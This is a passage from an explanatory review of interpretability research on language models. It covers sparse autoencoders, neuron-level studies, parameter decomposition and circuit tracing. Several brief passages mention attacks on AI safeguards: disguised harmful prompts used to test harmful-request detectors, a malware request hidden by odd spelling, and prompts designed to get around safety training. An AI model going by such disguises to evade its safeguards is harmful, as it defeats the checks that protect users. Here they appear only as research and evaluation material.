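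Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries converge on canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They first added features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for "make sure" that resembled nothing in the 768-feature dictionary. Others carried information that the smaller dictionary already had, so they made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing features.

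Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of another sparse autoencoder. A feature for Albert Einstein was partly a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given a list of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. The experiment shows that many features can be divided, but it doesn't show that the parts are the true units.

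It is also unclear whether the true units, if there are any, are single concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives sparse autoencoder features from an older theory that represents a sentence by pairing each word with its grammatical role. In that theory, "actor as subject" combines a word and a role, much as "blue square" combines a colour and a shape.

### Readable features in random networks

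Easily named features might reflect patterns in text rather than anything a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models with random ones, then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models' activations. In the larger models, of up to 6.9 billion weights, the features' names scored about as well as those from the trained model. The scores fell nearly to chance when each occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers as its input, so that the input no longer identified the token.

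The features were different, though. In the random models, most responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that after they shuffled their small model's weights, the features that made sense were mostly for single tokens. So trained networks do contain something more, but the standard score for names can't detect it, because a feature for a single word such as "span" is very easy to name.

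Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder partly random instead. Some versions fixed the encoder's weights or the decoder's directions at random values, and another let each direction move at most 37° from its random start. On standard tests with a Gemma model, these versions scored close to fully trained autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90 for names, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge). The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, while a direction that moves by 37° can reach an overlap of 0.6 with a perpendicular target.

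Their other experiment is harder to dismiss, because they knew the right answer. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another design found 3 of the 3,200 even though it reconstructed the activations about as well as before. A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right parts.

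### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether the features help with the practical task of recognising harmful user requests. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on different datasets, which included tricks not seen in training. Some test prompts disguised a harmful request, and others contained harmful text but only asked the model for something innocent, such as synonyms for key words in the text.

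The team measured how often each method ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe did so more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them but did worse than the probe on the new prompts, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse, by about 4 or 5 percentage points on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

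The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect such flaws too. Across many datasets, it found that sparse autoencoders occasionally did better but had no consistent advantage.

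The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might do worse in this comparison. Marks saw the experiment as a test of whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and thought there was never a strong reason to expect that. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap suggested the features were not the right concepts. The team was also pessimistic because several other applications had failed. Marks's objection seems right about this one test, since judging whether something is "harmful" may draw on hundreds of concepts, but it doesn't explain why information is missing from the reconstructions.

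Probes also need labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of. In one well-known case, researchers searched a network that played the board game Othello for directions meaning "black has a piece here" and did not find them. The network represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary would not have depended on researchers guessing the right concept. They also built simple probes from the same few examples that had led them to useful features, and most of those probes failed to steer the model as intended. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no data can isolate the concept. Marks also granted that sparse autoencoders just do "fancy clustering" with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. Marks had always treated them that way, while many others had hoped for a complete and accurate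 account of the model.

### Imitating a layer instead of its activations

Some repairs change how the dictionary learns. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations on their own, so reconstruction error rises if a general feature fails to fire on cases that more specific features cover. Smith and colleagues thought this had substantially reduced absorption. Finding the right directions remained a problem, as the Matryoshka design was one of the three that found 7–9% of them in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. More training data may not solve this either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that dictionaries can function well without having reproducible features.

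A transcoder uses a sparse code to compute a feed-forward layer's output from its input. A sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the network, and doesn't show how the next layer uses them. Because a transcoder covers the whole layer, its encoder weights show what each feature responds to, and its decoder directions show what the feature adds to the residual stream. If an early feature's decoder direction overlaps strongly with a later feature's encoder weights, the first tends to activate the second. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also reports that transcoder features are easier to interpret, and researchers have since built graphs of whole computations from transcoders.

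However, a transcoder learns only from a layer's inputs and outputs, which is the gearbox problem again. The two small XOR networks described earlier show what can go wrong. Network A counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Network B has one unit for "only the first is on" and one for "only the second". Suppose we train a transcoder on network A's four inputs and outputs. Either pair of units would reproduce the outputs perfectly. The penalty over the four inputs would total 6λ for A's own units and 2λ for B's, so training would favour B's mechanism as the description of network A. According to that description, losing a unit could never cause a mistake on (1, 1), but A fails on exactly that input when it loses its second unit.

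### Gears or a description of the data?

Bricken and colleagues gave a good argument that their features are more than patterns in text. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them. If changing a feature changes the output as we would predict from its name, the name must capture something about the model.

This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they treat it as one part. Suppose that later layers in the blue-square example read the two numbers separately, one for colour and one for shape. Strengthening the "blue square" feature would still make the model write about blue squares, because its direction contains both numbers. The result would match the feature's name even though the network has no single part for blue squares. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in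 NLP* (2026) notes that a feature can be useful in a classifier or for controlling a model without establishing what the original model computes.

A single named feature can still be part of a gears-level claim. For example, the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction for errors in code, and that later layers use it, passed several tests it could have failed. But the dictionary as a whole is not a list of the network's gears. Its entries depend on how many the researcher allows, how heavily the loss penalises them and how often each concept occurs in the training text, all of which can change while the network stays the same.

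## Can the network's own neurons or weights serve as the parts?

Unlike the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a network's neurons and weights don't depend on a researcher's settings, and the network actually computes with them. But most researchers had given up on the neurons of language models, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 several groups studied these neurons again and found them much easier to interpret than researchers had expected.

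### What a modern neuron does

A plain ReLU neuron takes one weighted sum of its inputs. Many recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiply them:

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *x* is the residual stream's vector for one token, and *g* and *u* are two lists of weights belonging to the neuron. SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to *z* when *z* is large and close to zero when *z* is very negative, and it dips slightly below zero in between, though never below −0.28. The neuron then multiplies a third list of weights, *w*, by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The two sums can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

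| First sum (the gate) | Second sum | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7*w* |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7*w* |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28*w* |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28*w* |

When the first sum is positive, the gate is open and the neuron can have a strong effect in either direction. Researchers call these directions the neuron's poles and usually describe them separately, because adding *w* can serve quite a different purpose from subtracting it.

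Many kinds of text can open the gate, but the neuron can only add some multiple of *w*. This is why the texts that activate the Llama neuron that promotes "John" look incoherent even though its output is simple. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector that promotes "John" is −*w*.

One can find out which words a neuron promotes by comparing its output vector with the vector the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. The more the two overlap, the more the neuron raises that word's score. This works best near the end of the network. For earlier layers, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a linear map that shows which words an internal vector makes a model more likely to produce. They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or by moving a neuron's output to a different layer.

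In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters for tracing mechanisms because one neuron's influence on a later one depends on how much the first neuron's *w* overlaps with the second's *g* and *u*. If each layer used the stream differently, a large overlap might be meaningless.

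Facts were spread across many neurons, but those neurons could still be interpreted. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure, though, counts only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at once. A neuron that promotes one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would pass, because it never promotes both at once. The "John" neuron also passes, even though it doesn't show whether the model is representing hacking or the Bible.

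Researchers can also study what a neuron writes without running the model. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) noticed that neurons with a single coherent concept have high kurtosis when their weights are compared with the vocabulary. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raised the scores of 10 words in 1,000 equally and left the rest unchanged, the kurtosis would be about 98. Because some neurons mix several concepts, the method rotates a neuron's weights to find directions with higher kurtosis, with the aim of separating those concepts.

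Neurons also do fairly well at detecting harmful text, a practical task on which sparse autoencoders did badly at Google DeepMind. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without fitting anything to labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than a trained classifier. For steering, a neuron's *w* worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

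### A circuit of 200 neurons

Even if single neurons are readable, an explanation that needs hundreds of thousands of them for every sentence would be hard to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" rather than "likes", and measured how strongly it favoured the right verb over the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 pairs to test the choice. The sentences in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

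They ranked the neurons by

score = (activation on one sentence − activation on the other) × (change in the lead per unit of activation).

They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. If the circuit is faithful, the lead should survive. They also did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages, which should destroy the lead. A set of about 200 neurons, out of the model's 458,752, passed both tests almost perfectly. The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token it acts on, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower still.

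The same job took about as few sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons, and Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two technical choices. Previous researchers had used the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. Each output number is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything by itself, and circuits built from these numbers were about a hundred times larger.

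The other choice was how to estimate the change in the lead. Gradients are noisy in a deep network with many non-linear steps, so Arora and colleagues held some of those steps fixed at their values for the sentence in question (for example, they treated the attention weights as constants). This made the remaining calculation linear. They used this simplified model only to rank the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original network.

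One clear advantage of a circuit of neurons is that it avoids the unexplained error term that comes with a circuit of dictionary features, since a dictionary never reconstructs the activations exactly. The autoencoder circuits in this comparison could include that error term as one of their parts.

Still, choosing between "like" and "likes" is one of the simplest language tasks. The circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, so they leave out how the attention layers carry the subject's number to the verb's position. Arora and colleagues did find something similar on a harder task, in which the model must name the capital of the state that a city is in. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and steering them changed the answer.

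### The neuron for cats and cars

A circuit can be small and still consist of neurons that nobody can make sense of. The best-known example of such a neuron is one in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread out over several dog neurons. They concluded that the network had run out of room and was storing the car feature in unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could retrieve it. This circuit was the original illustration of superposition.

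In 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that both examples had been misread. No later neuron retrieves the car from the combination of dog neurons, so the car was not hidden there. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Finding a common element after the fact is easy, since almost any two objects share some shape. Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks are better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage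 of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, whereas on the superposition account they should have mixed unrelated things the most. A small network would have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one would have separate neurons for particular cars. These predictions could have failed, but they concern image networks, and language models have far more separate things to store.

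Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to new inputs that resemble those it already detects, then to inputs that resemble the new ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not seen how each step led to the next might reasonably call the finished neuron polysemantic.

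The difference between recursive generalisation and superposition matters for explanation. If a network combines whatever features happen not to interfere, as in superposition, then knowing one of a neuron's triggers gives no clue to the others. If recursive generalisation is right, the others should be a few small steps away, which does better on Valentine's test of whether one could work out a forgotten part from the rest. But a long enough chain of small steps could connect any two triggers, so to make the hypothesis refutable, someone would have to predict from a half-trained neuron which inputs it will start responding to next, or at least which ones it won't.

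### When does a neuron have one job?

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including some that also have a few minor, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both models and tools have changed since, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from cleaner neurons and how much from better methods for studying them.

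The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. It has a single job if we count only its strong activations, but several related jobs or one vague one if we include the weak ones. Whether a neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages has one job or two is a matter of taste.

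Cammarata concedes all this, and writes that the essay includes a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. Cammarata thinks it matters much more why several things share a neuron than how many there are. The essay also describes mistakes in the other direction. An automated tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often just predicting the word "boat". The tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed the connection.

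This reply is fair about the exact percentage, but deciding which things are related raises the same difficulty. A reader who expects neurons to be clean will see things as related more readily than one who doesn't. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. In the meantime, we can avoid the problem by asking whether a description predicts what the neuron does.

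### Descriptions that make predictions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested neurons in this way in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. The weak activations could easily have had a large combined effect. Suppose the 3,776 discarded neurons in a layer each contributed 0.01 to some quantity. Their contributions would add up to almost 38 if they all had the same sign, but typically to only about 0.6 in magnitude if the signs were random. The small rise in loss suggests that on ordinary text the discarded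 neurons rarely combine to produce an important effect.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. They reasoned that one can measure whether the network processes two inputs through the same connections, but that whether the inputs belong to the same concept is partly a matter of definition. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

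AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put these estimates into the network in place of the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that any such replacement could undo.
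- The agents wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass. A description as crude as "text about Colorado" would usually be enough to tell a passage about Denver from a random page. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. The third test is more impressive because it applies the description to data that wasn't used to produce it. However, a passage that makes the neuron fire confirms only one of its triggers, and there may be others that the description leaves out.

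The second test comes closest to what a gears-level explanation needs, because the description has to replace the neuron. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring its strong activations perfectly would undo 0.008 of that. A score of 73% means the description undoes about 0.006. For the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas at once, and the accuracy stayed the same. Nobody knows whether a language model would still work if verbal descriptions replaced most of its neurons at once. Small errors in each description could accumulate from layer to layer.

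### Which neurons, and which texts?

The 92.2% figure also excludes each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared experts are counted. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

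Inneratom-ai also found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in an expert look very selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This might not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

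In models without experts, a very large number of neurons still matter for a single token. At the same rise in loss, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, and the largest Qwen3 model that inneratom-ai tested needs 187,000. A grammatical choice may depend on only 200 neurons, but predicting ordinary text draws on many abilities at once.

A small average rise in loss can also hide large effects on rare or difficult inputs. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where both sums are negative (the last row of the table above). Even activations this small can evidently matter for some purposes.

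In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) extends this worry to all of Goodfire's results. People want to look inside models mainly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so it matters a great deal which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying nonsense, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, the strange tokens that make some models malfunction, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

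The same concern arose with the BERT neuron, whose apparent meaning changed when researchers switched to a different collection of text. Studying what a neuron writes helps somewhat, since *w* is the same on every input. But we can't tell from *w* when the gate will open on a kind of text nobody has tried.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Other researchers doubted that readable neurons change much, even if the findings hold. *Media Monitor* reports three reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it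 significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the claims are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied shows why combinations of parts matter. Each transistor is just a switch, but knowing this was not enough to explain how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*. Accurate descriptions of a network's neurons would be a better starting point than most researchers expected to have, but they would still need to work out how the neurons combine to produce the network's behaviour.

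Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which affect one another through a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. With 112 neurons for each dimension, their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to later neurons' input vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so almost every neuron has some direct influence on almost every later one, whether or not it serves any purpose.

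Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some of these weights are large enough to look important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found strong connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. To study the problem in a model simple enough to analyse, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how much each affects the output and whether that effect helps or harms. They still regard neurons as polysemantic, but even if each neuron had a single meaning, anyone reading connections straight from the weights would find many that do nothing useful.

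Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a way to reconcile the two views. On this account, a typical transformer uses something like superposition in its residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in its neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. This fits the figures for Llama, where the shortage of room is in the stream. If Linsefors is right, the neurons are good units for describing what the network computes, but the connections between them still need untangling.

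### Splitting the weights

Neurons also leave out part of the network, because attention layers don't have any. And a single computation might involve several neurons or attention heads. In 2025, Lucius Bushnaq helped develop parameter decomposition, a method that splits the weights themselves instead of choosing neurons or heads as parts in advance.

The method writes each table of weights *W* as a sum of simple components of the same shape:

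*W* = *C₁* + *C₂* + *C₃* + …

In later versions, each component measures how far the input extends along one direction and adds that multiple of another direction to the layer's output. The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them on any given input, so that its output stays the same when the others are shrunk or removed. Training encourages this sparsity with a penalty on the number of components needed, much like the sparsity penalty of an autoencoder.

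The five-feature network from *Toy Models of Superposition* is a good test because we know the right answer. Its *W* turns five features into two numbers. If we split *W* into two components, one for each number, almost any active feature would require both. With each feature present 10% of the time, the network would need roughly 0.8 components per input on average. Splitting *W* into five components, one for each feature, reduces this to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The penalty is therefore lower for the five-component split, and the first version of the method did recover one component per feature on this network.

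A component can matter on an input even if deleting it leaves the output unchanged. In the XOR network A, the two hidden units, ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) and ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1), read the same sum, so a single component can supply it to both. On the input (1, 1), the network outputs 0. If we delete the component, both units become inactive and the output is still 0. But if we halve it, the units give 1 and 0, and the output is 1. An improved version of the method therefore shrinks the supposedly idle components by random amounts during training instead of only deleting them.

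The same example shows an advantage of parameter decomposition over transcoders. A transcoder trained on network A's inputs and outputs would describe the mechanism of network B. Parameter decomposition could not make this mistake, because its components have to add up to network A's weights, which differ from B's. It also shows that A's two units share one input quantity, which a list of neurons would not.

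Goodfire has since extended the method from toy networks to a language model, in a version called VPD. VPD found fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than those layers have neurons, which Linsefors cites as evidence against superposition in neurons. If the network had packed in many more mechanisms than it has neurons, we would expect more components. But this inference assumes that VPD found all the mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders miss concepts that are rare in their training text, such as some of the London boroughs, and a penalty on the number of components could likewise make VPD merge or drop rare mechanisms.

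## How much do circuits explain in large language models?

Even a perfect list of features, neurons or weight components would only identify a network's parts. Researchers have traced the circuits through which these parts work together to produce several language model behaviours, and recent tests show how far these explanations apply beyond the prompts used to develop them.

### The name circuit

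The first detailed circuit in a language model was the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple rule gives the right answer: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit's attention heads follow roughly this rule:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where the first "John" was.
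2. At the last word, four heads pick up this record and use it to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Also at the last word, three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

Two more heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Eight others are backups for the name movers.

The record in the first step is mostly of the repeated name's position rather than the name itself, which would have been hard to guess from the model's answers. Wang and colleagues compared the damage from replacing this record with the damage from disrupting the four heads that read it. Using a record from a sentence where the repeated name stood somewhere else did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the heads. Using one from a sentence with a different name in the same place did less than 8% as much.

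The circuit alone keeps most of the correct name's lead over the wrong one, but it does not account for the feed-forward layers. GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all if all the feed-forward layers after the first are removed, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate what these layers contribute.

The three-step rule is also only partly right. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues designed to fool the model, "Mary" also occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that the rule then gives no clear way to choose which name to suppress. The rule correctly predicts a weakness, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 small still got most of these sentences right.

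GPT-2 small picks the right name more than 99% of the time, so a circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model almost perfectly but explain none of its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the mistakes separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the original circuit and three found by automated methods, setting everything outside each circuit to its average. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes, while choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half.

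The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close, so it did not arise only because mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can easily reverse. They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Much of what caused the mistakes therefore lay in heads that the original circuit had left out.

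### Tracing a single answer

The name circuit was a research project about one kind of sentence. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for drawing the circuit behind a language model's answer to almost any single prompt. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly features and the connections show how strongly one affects another. Researchers make one as follows:

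1. They train a transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with sparse features. In this version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much each token attends to every earlier one. They then treat these attention weights as constants, along with the divisors in the normalization steps.
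3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's output on this prompt, they add an error term that makes up the difference. The replacement model now gives exactly the same answer as the original.
4. They compute the direct effect of each feature on each later one.
5. They prune the graph, removing the nodes and connections that contribute least to the answer. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
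6. They group similar features by hand, name the groups, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

The fourth step is simple because the second has removed every non-linear operation between one feature and the next. The effect is just a product:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to that feature's input. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if its total input exceeds a threshold.

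*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin", which it could have done by working out the state first or by memorising a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then both promoted "Austin".

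The researchers tested this by inhibiting each group of features. Without the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. Without the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the "California" features. When they substituted these for the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, but the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

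In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". Steering towards a different final word worked only there. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for a word of their choice, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

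### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining the results of separate paths through the graph. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method children learn at school, which is to carry the 1.

The second path contains a feature for the combination "ends in 6, ends in 9", much like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why some such intermediate step is necessary. A feature for "the sum is 5" that took its input directly from the two numbers would have to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But its inputs on these two problems have the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so the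 feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. This is essentially the argument that rules out a linear formula for XOR.

Interventions confirmed that the two paths are largely separate. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, and suppressing the "ends in 9" features changed it to 91. Adding 9 to 9 in the last place would explain the 98, but by the same reasoning, the second intervention should have added 6 to 6 and given 92. The graph showed which digit would change, but not what it would change to.

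### The limits of attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies they published are among these successes. An experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to see the overall picture in an attribution graph, and testing it can take longer. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

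The replacement model is also imperfect. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model led to the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original got right without being very confident. Error terms make the outputs match, but this doesn't show that the mechanisms match. A better test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Sometimes the error terms hide the whole mechanism. For example, the model refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

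The biggest omission is attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The method holds the attention weights constant, so it records what information moved between tokens but not why. A graph of the name task would have the same gap. It could show that the output "Mary" came from the earlier "Mary", but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is what most of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found determines.

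### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train transformers without tangled circuits. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

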